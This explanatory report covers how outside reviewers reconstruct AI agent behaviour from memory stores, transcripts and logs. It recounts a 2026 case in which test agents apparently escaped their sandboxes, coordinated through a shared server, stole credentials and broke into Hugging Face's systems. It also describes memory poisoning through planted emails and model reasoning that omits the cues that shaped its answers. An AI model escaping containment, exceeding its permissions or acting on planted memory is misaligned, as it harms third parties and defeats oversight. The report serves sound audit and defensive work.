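# Retroactive auditing of AI memory and logs: what external reviewers can and cannot reconstruct

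## What does an after-the-fact audit of AI memory have to establish?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. It reads messages and documents, calls tools such as a mail client or a payment system, and uses the results to choose its next step. Many agents also have a memory, which is text that the agent stores in one session and can retrieve in a later one, so an email from August can affect a payment in October. A retroactive audit of that memory starts after something has gone wrong, or after someone suspects it has. A reviewer from outside the companies that built and ran the agent collects the surviving records and tries to work out how the agent came to act as it did.

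*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people use loosely. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and who is responsible for a violation. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence. A competent auditor can therefore fail because nobody kept the evidence. Evidence is especially likely to be missing from agent memory because of the way agents write it.

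### How an agent's memory works

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next. Apart from its training, it has only its context window, the text it receives when it produces an output. Developers can't rely on pasting the whole history into the window every time, because histories outgrow even windows of a million tokens (word fragments) and models tend to miss facts in the middle of a long input. So most long-running agents store information outside the model and retrieve it when needed.

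*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten memory systems and divides the memory process into seven stages. The system receives an input, such as a user's message, a document or the result of a tool call (ingestion). It turns the input into one or more memory entries (construction) and saves them (storage). When a new query comes in, often weeks later, the system selects the entries that seem relevant, usually by similarity of wording or meaning (retrieval). Software adds those entries to the context window beside the new query (prompt assembly), and the model produces its answer or action (generation). The seventh stage, maintenance, is supposed to merge duplicates and remove stale entries, but Omri and colleagues found it weak or absent in many current systems, so entries accumulate.

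How memory entries are constructed matters most to a reviewer. The simplest systems copy the raw messages with their timestamps, a method that *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) calls direct archiving. A reviewer who has the original messages can match these entries word for word. Other systems use consolidation, in which a language model rewrites the conversation into shorter entries. Some consolidate at fixed points, while in others the agent's own model determines when to write an entry and what to include.

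Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe Mem0, a widely cited example of consolidation. Each time a new pair of messages comes in, typically one from the user and one from the assistant, the system builds a prompt from that pair, a running summary of the conversation and a handful of recent messages (ten in their experiments). A model extracts candidate facts from the new pair, using the rest as background. For each candidate, the system looks up the ten most similar entries in the store, and the model selects one of four operations: ADD creates a new entry, UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing one, DELETE removes an entry that the new information contradicts, and NOOP leaves the store unchanged.

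The running summary is a model's rewrite, so a misreading in it can affect how a new fact is extracted. UPDATE can also combine material from two conversations into one stored sentence. Other systems put more steps between the conversation and the stored memory. *PSD* (2026) describes a pipeline called MEMORA that makes separate model calls to split the input into segments, describe the context of each segment, extract facts, generate search cues and decide whether to update an older entry. A detail can be lost or changed at any of these calls.

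### Memory entries are not logs

Agents leave other records besides their memory. These records have different authors and purposes, though it is easy to treat them all as "the logs".

| Record | Who writes it | What it is for | Example from an accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | Usually a language model; sometimes software that copies text verbatim | Steering the agent in later sessions | A sentence about where invoices go |
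| Log | The software around the model, as it runs | Monitoring and debugging by engineers | A line recording a memory write at 09:14 in session 31 |
| Transcript | The same software, which saves messages, tool calls, tool results and visible reasoning in order | Continuing or rereading a session | The manager's message, or the text of an email that the mail tool returned |
| Metadata | Mostly software, sometimes the model | Sorting and finding records | Date, session number, author, channel |

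Only the memory entry exists mainly for the model to use again in later sessions. It isn't designed as evidence about the past, and it often lacks the information such evidence would need. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) models a well-governed stored item as a record with eight fields: the value (the remembered content), the authority that lets it influence an action, its scope, whether and how it may change, its provenance (the sources and transformations that produced it), a handle linking it to the actions it influenced, its type (evidence, preference, policy and so on) and a timestamp. The paper reports that the value is the only field that most memory systems represent explicitly. Of the 435 works it surveys, 269 touch on retrieving stored items and 88 on auditing them. Where the provenance field is missing, an auditor can inspect what an entry contains now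 but has no recorded lineage to trace.

### One sentence with three possible histories

Suppose a company's AI accounts assistant holds the memory entry "Supplier invoices go to account 4471". In October the assistant pays a supplier's invoice into that account, and the supplier complains that no money has arrived. An external reviewer finds the entry in the memory store, but it could have got there in at least three ways.

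The finance manager may have typed the sentence in August as an instruction. Or the agent may have read it in an email from an unknown sender while sorting the inbox, and stored it. Or the agent may have combined two of the manager's remarks. She might have said one day that supplier invoices should all go to a single account, and a week later that the new account was 4471, meaning the account for travel refunds. A consolidation step that looks for "complementary information" could easily join the two.

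The stored sentence is identical in all three cases, so a reviewer cannot tell from the text alone which one happened, and the review's conclusions depend on which it was. If the manager typed the instruction, the agent did as it was told. If the sentence came from the email, whoever allowed incoming mail to write payment rules into memory needs to fix that, and the company may have a fraud to report. If the agent merged two remarks, there was no attack and the fault lies in the memory software.

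The email history is plausible. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia on how an attacker can plant a false fact once, through an ordinary web page or email, and have an assistant act on it weeks later. He says the attack leaves no malware or stolen credentials for a security team to find, though so far mainly researchers have demonstrated it. The merged history needs no attacker, which is a reason to consider it even when an attack looks like the obvious explanation.

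### Origin, support, influence and integrity

To explain the misdirected payment, the reviewer has to find out what source the agent actually made the entry from (origin), whether the available history justifies what the entry states (support), whether the entry changed what the agent did (influence), and whether the records are still as the system first wrote them (integrity). The example shows why an answer to one of these questions can't stand in for an answer to another.

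A reviewer can find support for an entry without finding its origin. Suppose the agent stored the sentence from the email in August, and the manager happened to type the same instruction in September. A reviewer who searches the history will find the manager's message and can fairly say that the entry has support. But the entry still came from the email, and the agent still stores payment rules from strangers. A reviewer can also find the origin of an entry that has no support. In the merged history, the reviewer might trace the entry with complete certainty to two genuine remarks by an authorised person, but those remarks don't support it because they were about different accounts.

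*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, builds this separation into its definitions. A derivation link between two items means that a system produced one by transforming the other, whether or not the transformation was correct. A support link means that the content of one item warrants the content of the other. Software can record some facts about how an agent ran, but it cannot detect support directly, so someone has to judge it. For a claim-level audit, Wang and colleagues want a fixed threshold for what counts as a warrant and a report of how far the judges agreed.

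To establish that a memory entry influenced a payment, an audit has to show that the payment would have gone elsewhere without the entry. If the invoice also had "4471" printed at the bottom, the agent may have copied the number from there, and the entry may have been in the context window without making any difference. A log can record that the system retrieved the entry a second before the payment, which is a reason for suspicion, but the log would look the same whether or not the agent relied on the entry. Wang and colleagues conclude that no amount of extra detail in a log can establish this kind of dependence. It takes replay (running the agent again on the recorded inputs), ablation (removing the item to see whether the behaviour changes) or tracking the flow of information while the agent runs. They recommend that a company that wants an auditable agent log individual steps and spend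 the rest of its budget on the means to replay and on a procedure for judging support, rather than on finer logging.

Influence also doesn't imply support because, in their words, "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". The email history is an example, if the agent did pay because of the entry.

Integrity concerns whether the records have been tampered with, not whether they describe events accurately. After the supplier complained, an employee with access to the store could have changed the author field of the entry from "email" to "user". The reviewer would then read a record of an instruction that the manager never gave. But an intact record can also be wrong. If the software labelled the entry "user" in August because the email arrived during the manager's session, even a fully secure log would preserve that mistake. Memory is harder to check than an ordinary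 log because consolidation routinely rewrites entries. If the store keeps no earlier versions, a reviewer cannot tell from the store alone whether a changed sentence is the result of a legitimate UPDATE or a cover-up.

Integrity matters most of the four questions, because if the record was altered, the answers to the other three are unreliable. Nian and colleagues make the same point about their own list of questions for an auditor of agents: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They argue that any one of these can fail while the others hold, but that the rest depend on trustworthy evidence. Integrity is also the least developed part in practice. Wang and colleagues looked at published descriptions of systems that record agent behaviour and found none that reported tamper-evidence or signatures for its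 traces, so a reviewer can trust those traces only as much as they trust whoever holds them.

### Who the reviewers are, and what they get to see

An external reviewer is a person or body outside both the developer and the operator who examines the records after the event. Some work at evaluation institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* recounts how the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Other reviewers are investigators whom a company calls in after a breach, or regulators, who stand to receive reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act, which also imposes duties to keep logs.

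*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for contracted audits of the leading AI developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can rule out material deception only at the highest level, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. For now, memory auditors therefore often have to take the company's word that its records are intact. The proposal also leaves out companies that only deploy other firms' models, and the operator of an accounts assistant may well be such a company.

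Most authors speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but "grey-box" has two different meanings. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of the model's internals, such as its output probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), it means that the investigator has the logs, prompts, retrieval stores and tool-call records but no view of the internals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls access to code, documentation and data "outside-the-box". For questions about memory, it is simpler to name what the reviewer holds: outputs only, an export of the memory store, full transcripts, or a working copy of the system.

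Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much an investigator's access matters. A financial firm's assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate. The model's provider, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has its logs and retrieval store, finds that a suspect stored document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. The regulator, which has only outputs, can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic but not where it comes from, and later learns that the provider has since updated the model. They say that nobody has yet tested their framework on a body of real investigations, but it is plausible that three parties would reach different findings about the same incident because they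 had access to different material.

In the invoice example, a reviewer who has only the outputs sees the payment and the agent's messages. The reviewer can ask the agent why it chose account 4471, but the fluent reply will be newly generated text. Wang and colleagues rank such self-reports as the weakest kind of evidence, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory entry it never mentions.

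An export of the memory store confirms that the sentence exists and may include a date or an author field. Without such metadata, a reviewer cannot tell the three histories apart. The export also shows the store only as it was when the export was made, so if the company made it in November, it may differ from what the agent retrieved in October.

With full transcripts, the reviewer can look for the manager's instruction, the email and the two separate remarks, and judge which of them would justify the entry. If the transcript includes the assembled context, the reviewer can also check whether it contained the entry when the model made the payment. But consolidation often runs as a separate model call outside the conversation, so the session transcript may not contain the step that produced the entry. If the manager and the email both supplied the same sentence, the reviewer may not be able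 to tell which one the entry came from. The transcript also doesn't establish whether the entry influenced the payment.

With a working copy of the system, the reviewer can rerun the October session without the entry and see where the money goes. This is the only one of the four levels that tests the entry's influence directly, and it is the most demanding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a replay can depend on: the model version, the inference settings, the random seed, the state of the retrieval store and of the tools, and any updates the provider has made since. Even if the reviewer reproduces all of these conditions, the model may not give the same output twice, so one rerun proves little. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note that reviewers tend to get only partial access. A reviewer may well have transcripts without the retrieval store.

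Outsiders who depend on public disclosures are far from able to build such a copy. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security vendor Manifold Security counted 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Public reports gave the exact model and version for only 12% of them. A regulator or a contracted auditor can ask for more than a company publishes, but has to ask before the provider retires or updates the model that made the payment.

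## What records does an AI agent leave by default?

A company that never changes its agent's logging settings still ends up with a lot of evidence on its disk, because the software needs most of it to run. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) catalogued that evidence for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files, control a browser and send email.

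OpenClaw is a favourable case for a reviewer because its code is public, it runs on the owner's machine, and it keeps its memory in text files that anyone can open. An assistant that runs on its vendor's servers may leave its customer with much less to examine.

### How the study worked

Gruber and Hilgert tested the assistant OpenClaw, version 2026.2.2-3, on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They first read the source code to learn where the program could store data. Then they saved an image of the disk before and after each action and ran a script that listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamp. The actions included installing the assistant, sending it text and voice messages, adding calendar events and having it start a subagent, a temporary helper that takes on part of a task. After filtering out changes that Linux makes in the background,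 they opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had typed.

This method ties each trace to the action that produced it, so investigators can use the results to decide where to look. The study didn't test how well an outsider could reconstruct an unknown incident from the same disk. Gruber and Hilgert also didn't examine main memory, network traffic, or how long the traces last.

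### What the disk held

Nearly all of the records sat in one hidden folder, and the session transcripts were the most informative. Each line of a transcript is a record with its own identifier and its parent's, so a reviewer can put the records in order. The lines contain the user's messages with their times, the model's replies, any reasoning the model's provider returned, and a marker wherever the software summarised the earlier conversation to save space (compaction). Messages from Telegram also carry a header with the sender's name, handle and account number. When a session was deleted, OpenClaw kept its transcript but renamed the file and dropped it from the index.

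OpenClaw recorded each tool call as two entries. The first contained the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and a unique identifier. The second repeated the identifier and added the tool's output, the time and an error flag. If the accounts assistant from the invoice example ran on OpenClaw, a reviewer could read the account number the model passed to the payment tool and what the tool returned, without relying on what the assistant told the manager.

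The transcript also contains text that the user never saw. For example, with Google's Gemini models, OpenClaw forwarded only the text marked as the final answer. If the model had expressed doubt about the account number in its reasoning, the manager would not have seen it, but a reviewer can read it later.

The agent's memory was a set of text files. When the user asked it to remember something, it added a note to a file named after the day's date, and it had instructions to read the two most recent of these files at the start of each session. Longer-lived facts went into MEMORY.md, which the software inserted into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any message. USER.md held details about the user, such as a time zone and current projects. These files are plain text, so a reviewer sees no source for a line unless the agent wrote one down.

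OpenClaw also kept backups of its settings file. A reviewer can estimate which model, channels and permissions were in force on a given day by taking the latest backup with a last-change date before that day. Comparing successive backups shows which settings changed and when, such as when the assistant began to accept WhatsApp messages.

The disk held each scheduled job's definition and a history of its runs, with times and outcomes. A reviewer can use that history to identify actions that no user message prompted. But a request for a reminder could lead the agent either to create a scheduled job or to add a line to a file of periodic tasks, so finding no job doesn't show that nobody asked for a reminder.

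A subagent leaves records in its parent's transcript, its own transcript and a small registry. The parent's transcript contains the call that started the subagent and the task it received, and the registry lists when each subagent started and ended. By default, OpenClaw clears registry entries an hour after creating them, and sometimes sooner, but the subagent's transcript often stays on the disk.

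Gruber and Hilgert suggest using all these records together to sort each action into one of four groups: the user instructed it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence is inconclusive.

### What the disk did not hold

The runtime logs were the first records OpenClaw deleted. It wrote them to a temporary folder and, whenever its logging component started, deleted any file older than 24 hours. An operator who restarts the assistant two days after an incident, perhaps to stop it doing more harm, can therefore destroy the logs. The *Logging* page of OpenClaw's current documentation gives the same 24-hour limit.

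Losing the logs matters because they repeat the identifier of each tool call, which lets a reviewer check them against the transcript. A call that appears only in the logs suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. The logs also listed the tools available to the model during a run, which the longer-lived records didn't do reliably.

OpenClaw assembled the context window from transcript messages and memory files and didn't store the result. A reviewer can collect the messages and the current versions of the memory files, but no file contains exactly what the model received just before it made the payment.

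The session index could include a list of the files that the software had inserted into the prompt, with their names, locations and lengths in characters. Gruber and Hilgert warn that this list may be missing or may describe only the latest recorded state. If the October session continued after the payment, the list could refer to a later prompt. Even a complete list doesn't include the files' text, so the reviewer still has to find the version of each file from the day of the payment.

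### Rebuilding an old version of a memory file

A memory file on disk shows only its current text. Gruber and Hilgert recover earlier versions from the transcript, which contains the details of each file operation that the agent carried out through its read, write and edit tools. Suppose the accounts assistant's transcripts contain three calls that changed MEMORY.md:

- 4 August, write: create the file with the text "Supplier invoices go to one account".
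- 11 August, edit: replace "one account" with "account 4471".
- 3 November, edit: replace "4471" with "2208".

A reviewer who opens the file in late November finds account 2208, which doesn't explain the October payment. Applying the 11 August edit to the 4 August text gives "Supplier invoices go to account 4471". The file still contained this text in October, because the next edit came in November. The reviewer also knows which session to search for the messages and documents that came just before the 11 August edit. If the surviving transcripts don't go back to the file's creation, the reviewer can start from the result of a read call, which contains the text as the agent found it.

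The method works only if every change went through those tools. If an employee used a text editor to change 4471 to another number in MEMORY.md on 15 September, the transcript would not record the edit, and the rebuilt October text would be wrong. A later read call could expose the problem because its result wouldn't match the rebuilt text, but the mismatch would show only that something had changed the file between two dates. If the employee restored the old text before the agent next read the file, there would be no mismatch.

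Changes the agent makes through the command line are harder to classify. The transcript contains the command, and a reviewer can work out what a simple one did, but a script may have changed the file in ways the command doesn't reveal. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* acknowledges that the software doesn't fully track such writes. It also warns that transcripts can include failed edits, so a reviewer has to check the result of each call before applying the edit.

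In newer versions of OpenClaw, a background process called dreaming consolidates daily notes into MEMORY.md by default, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. The memory software makes these changes itself, so a reviewer who replays only the agent's write and edit calls would miss them. As a partial substitute, the software saves the file's previous text each time it accepts a rewrite and adds a summary of the change to a diary called DREAMS.md, according to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*. A reviewer of a current installation needs those saved copies as well as the transcripts.

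### Reasoning summaries as partial evidence

If the transcript includes the model's reasoning, it may contain a line such as "memory gives account 4471, so I will pay into that". OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider returns, which varies by model. Some models return the full text, but providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary and an encrypted version that the reviewer can't read. Gruber and Hilgert nevertheless found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive.

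Such a summary is better evidence than an explanation the reviewer asks for afterwards, because it dates from the time of the action. But the provider may leave something out when it summarises the reasoning, and the reasoning may never have mentioned what affected the answer. Gruber and Hilgert cite evaluations by providers and independent researchers, which found that reasoning models often fail to mention cues that shaped their answers. If a summary mentions the memory entry, the reviewer has good reason to investigate the entry further, but the lack of a mention is weak grounds for clearing it.

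### What a timestamp or an author field proves

Suppose the entry about account 4471 lists the author as "agent", the time as 09:14 on 11 August and the session number as 31. If the record is intact, these fields show that the agent's process saved the entry at that time in that session, but not where the information came from. Because the agent wrote the entry, the fields would be the same whether it was recording the manager's instruction or a sentence from an email it had opened for her.

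Author fields can also mislead a reviewer about who wrote a message. In OpenClaw's subagent transcripts, the task has the role "user", although the main agent wrote it. A reviewer who read only that file might conclude that a person gave the order. The header of a Telegram message identifies the account that sent it, but the manager may have been forwarding a supplier's text.

The same problem arises in the records of other software the agent uses. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* describes an agent whose actions in an organisation's connected tools appear in each tool's audit log under the agent's own service accounts. If a payment system kept such a log, a reviewer could see that the agent made a payment but would have to look elsewhere to find out who asked for it.

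Dates are most useful for ruling out a source. If the suspicious email arrived on 12 August and the agent saved the entry on 11 August, the entry didn't come from that email. This requires the date the text was first saved, but many date fields show the latest change instead. OpenClaw now keeps a trust record for the whole MEMORY.md file, with the time and session of the latest write that the software tracked. Its developers warn that this may not be the write that led the software to mark the file as untrusted. A reviewer who assumed that a bad entry came from the recorded session could investigate the wrong conversation.

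### What earlier studies recovered

Researchers who examined AI software before the OpenClaw study mostly recovered less. Gruber and Hilgert compare their findings with two investigations published in 2024. Walker and colleagues studied AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building programs in which several agents work together. Dragonas and colleagues studied the ChatGPT mobile app, which was then a chat program, not an agent. Gruber and Hilgert used the published lists of artefacts for the comparison and ran no new tests.

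| Evidence | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Full text or summaries, depending on the provider | None recovered | None on the phone |
| Configuration | Settings, backups, persona files | Agent definitions and system prompt in the program's scripts | App preferences, custom instructions, account details |
| Memory | Daily notes, MEMORY.md, USER.md, search index | Conversation held only in working memory, lost when the session ended | Saved conversations, but no persistent agent memory |
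| Messages | Transcripts and attachments | Encrypted network traffic | Chats, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions | Paired tool calls and results, job histories | No structured record recovered | Almost none |

AutoGen may have left evidence even where its cell is empty, because Walker and colleagues used traditional disk, memory and network forensics and didn't look for reasoning or structured tool calls as evidence. But AutoGen had also dropped its runtime logging by then, so a developer who wanted a record of the agents' actions would have had to add one.

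The ChatGPT app's model probably runs entirely on OpenAI's servers, so an investigator with the phone has the conversation and some account data but no record of the reasoning or actions behind the model's answers.

In 2024, Chernyshev and colleagues analysed invocation logs, which record the calls software makes to a language model, to reconstruct what users intended, how they used the model and whether they misused it. These logs could be especially useful for questions about memory, because a company that logs the full text of each call has the assembled context window that Gruber and Hilgert couldn't find on OpenClaw's disk.

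### What current products store by default

According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the software now keeps sessions and transcripts in a database for each agent. The separate transcript files that Gruber and Hilgert examined in their study remain only as legacy or archived material. An investigator who followed the study's list of file locations on a current installation could wrongly conclude that the transcripts were missing.

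The developers have also at least partly addressed the missing context window. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes a "flight recorder" that captures a timeline of each run, including the prompt, system prompt and tools sent to the model. If the recorder was running in October and its data survives, the reviewer can check whether the prompt included the sentence about account 4471. Exported bundles are redacted, so an external reviewer should ask for the underlying events, which OpenClaw stores with the sessions.

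A separate audit ledger, which is on by default, lists when each agent run and tool action started and finished. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, the ledger covers the last 30 days and at most 100,000 rows, and it never stores prompts, tool arguments or results. For the invoice, it would show when the payment tool ran but not which account the money went to. Records of incoming and outgoing messages are off by default, and so are the more detailed records of who or what started a run. The software can also lose entries in a crash or when its queue is full, and the developers warn that a missing entry does not prove that a run or action didn't happen.

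OpenClaw now stores several fields with each memory entry in its search index. One field gives the origin's class: "owner" for text that the owner typed in a trusted channel, "agent" for what the agent derived from the owner's content, "untrusted" for material from outside, and "system" for runtime instructions. Other fields give the kind of session, the time of the observation and a key that links newer versions of a fact to older ones. Ordinary program code assigns the class, so a false statement in an email that it comes from the owner can't change the email's class.

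The code can still assign the wrong class. OpenClaw marks the rest of a turn as untrusted when a tool's output is labeled as coming from the network, but tools that read local files don't add this label. If the agent had saved the stranger's invoice to disk and read it from there while working for the manager, it could have stored the account number under the class "agent", as though the manager had provided it.

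OpenClaw also records the source sessions of entries that it draws automatically from past conversations, and it keeps these links when it merges entries. Handwritten notes, direct edits by the agent and entries that predate the feature may have no such link. A link identifies only the session, not the message, so if the manager's instruction and the email both came up in session 31, it would not help the reviewer choose between them.

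Other products attach different information to a memory entry. Hermes Agent, an assistant from Nous Research, keeps a database of session details, model settings and the full message history, according to the company's *Session Storage*. A reviewer can search this material, but it doesn't by itself connect a memory entry to a message. Zep, a company that sells agent memory, keeps each source word for word as an "episode" and gives every derived fact a list of the episodes behind it. The company explains that a single source number would not be enough, because a model often extracts a fact from several sources at once and words it differently from all of them. The list also grows when a later episode repeats the fact. If the sentence came from an email in August and the manager typed the same instruction in September, the list would include both, and the reviewer would have to compare the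 episodes' dates to see which came first.

SurrealDB's *Provenance and traceability* describes the most detailed set of fields. Each stored fact has a source record with the type of source, the message or document it came from, the session, a trust rating and the exact position of the supporting words in the original text. A fact that the software derived from other facts also links to them. This is the vendor's description of its own product, and a customer may be running an older version or different settings. Ding and colleagues found in their survey that fields like these are far from standard, so a reviewer who opens an unfamiliar store should expect to find only the stored sentence and perhaps a date.

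## What did outside reviewers reconstruct in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated using its own systems' records. OpenAI had its server logs and the agents' transcripts. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked from copies of the agents' transcripts and messages that OpenAI gave them. All of them published findings, so readers can compare what investigators could establish from each kind of record.

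The case is also relevant to memory because the agents left notes for one another on a shared server. Agents that found the notes acted on them, much as the accounts assistant acted on an entry from an earlier session.

### How the intrusion unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But the sandboxes could all reach the same server, which supplied software packages through a program called Artifactory.

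OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August. On 8 July the agents found a way through the package server to the internet and began using directory names on that server as a message board. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They took private data, source code and more credentials before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

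Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected with the package server, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. They found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

OpenAI had seen warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced a network scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the package server, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found evidence that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July.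 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

An outsider could have seen very little of this. Hugging Face may have had traces of one episode in May, when agents in an unrelated training run used exposed tokens to set up a small application on its platform. But the tokens belonged to ordinary users, so there may have been nothing to show that an AI company's agents had made the requests.

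### What each party's records could answer

| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do inside Hugging Face? | Could reconstruct it from its own event records | Could follow the agents' commands and the results they got back | Relied on the two companies for the technical details |
| Who ran the agents? | Did not know on 16 July | Knew, once it had connected its agents to the intrusion | Learned it from OpenAI |
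| How did the agents coordinate? | Did not have the message board | Had the board and the transcripts | Had copies of both |
| Why did they attack? | Could infer it only from what they did | Had their recorded reasoning | Had their recorded reasoning |
| How did training lead to this? | Had no records | Had the training runs | Agreed to leave this out of scope |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, enough to describe how the intruder got in, gained privileges and moved through its internal systems. By then it had also concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not yet know which model powered the agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without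 knowing who was behind it.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare their findings to establish the link. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were examining files that the agents had stored under a user's account at an outside company, which OpenAI doesn't name. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the same account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

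The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since the agents had picked up some of their credentials on the open internet, where anyone could have found them. The hostname was much more specific, so Hugging Face had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, although OpenAI's report doesn't give the date when Hugging Face found it or recognised what it was.

Outside forensic specialists supported Hugging Face's work, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but the published accounts still differ in places. Citing Hugging Face's timeline, Dubach dates the first recovered command that ran with full control of an outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents first ran code in a sandbox hosted by the cloud company Modal at 08:30 that day and first gained full control of it at 11:34. The two companies may mean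 different sandboxes or may have applied different standards of confirmation, but readers can't tell without the underlying records.

OpenAI's account is the only one of how the behaviour originated in training. The company reviewed the recorded reasoning from past training runs and found that agents had sometimes been rewarded for probing their surroundings in ways it had not intended. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In a summary post, OpenAI says it worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. But CrowdStrike was advising the company under review, and METR did not examine the training runs.

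### What METR received

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a report by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free access to its models, access they value at about $400,000.

The outside reviewers interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they had no direct access to the company's systems. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the reviewers could not run a replay to test whether a particular message had led an agent to join in.

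METR received the message board as a copy of one part of the package server, with about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages, and most of those were fragments of files. METR reassembled them into roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. With an allowance for entries it could not classify, the total is more than 70,000.

### How METR found out that most of the transcripts were missing

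On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much of the activity this selection covered, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

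METR had already submitted two drafts by then. It had asked for broader data on 3 August but was willing to publish without it if the report stated the gap. OpenAI at first preferred that option because collecting the data would take time. OpenAI changed its mind after running its own test, and METR went back for the third visit. This time OpenAI selected transcripts with a plain text search for the board's location, which found 1,196. With the earlier transcripts, METR had about 1,300.

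METR then repeated the test with 100 new messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the dataset holds only a bit over 90% of their activity on the board. Some transcripts stop early, and others have gaps because an agent's container (the isolated system where it ran commands) had reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's own memory of the missing period, and one agent noted in its reasoning that it was looking at messages it did not remember sending.

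This is a good test, and other reviewers could copy it wherever two records describe the same events, but it can only find gaps on one side. It would miss an agent that took part in the attack without posting, or a conversation held somewhere else. METR found agents exchanging files through outside services, and judges that this was a small share of the total. The copy of the board may also be incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the server and could have deleted messages. METR found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones.

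### Who wrote what, and when

Any agent could post to the board under any name. On 13 July one agent apologised for mistakenly posting under another's name, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that had posted them, rather than relying on the names, and found that each name usually belonged to one agent.

METR used the same tracing to partly reconstruct how instructions spread. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The agent that found some the next day wrote in its reasoning that it had to report to a third agent, and METR infers that the third agent had passed on the request. METR couldn't go back to the transcripts to check this because it added the episode after leaving OpenAI's premises.

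The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date. It assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw the time at *t₀* and again *n* steps later at *t₁*, then step *k* gets the time

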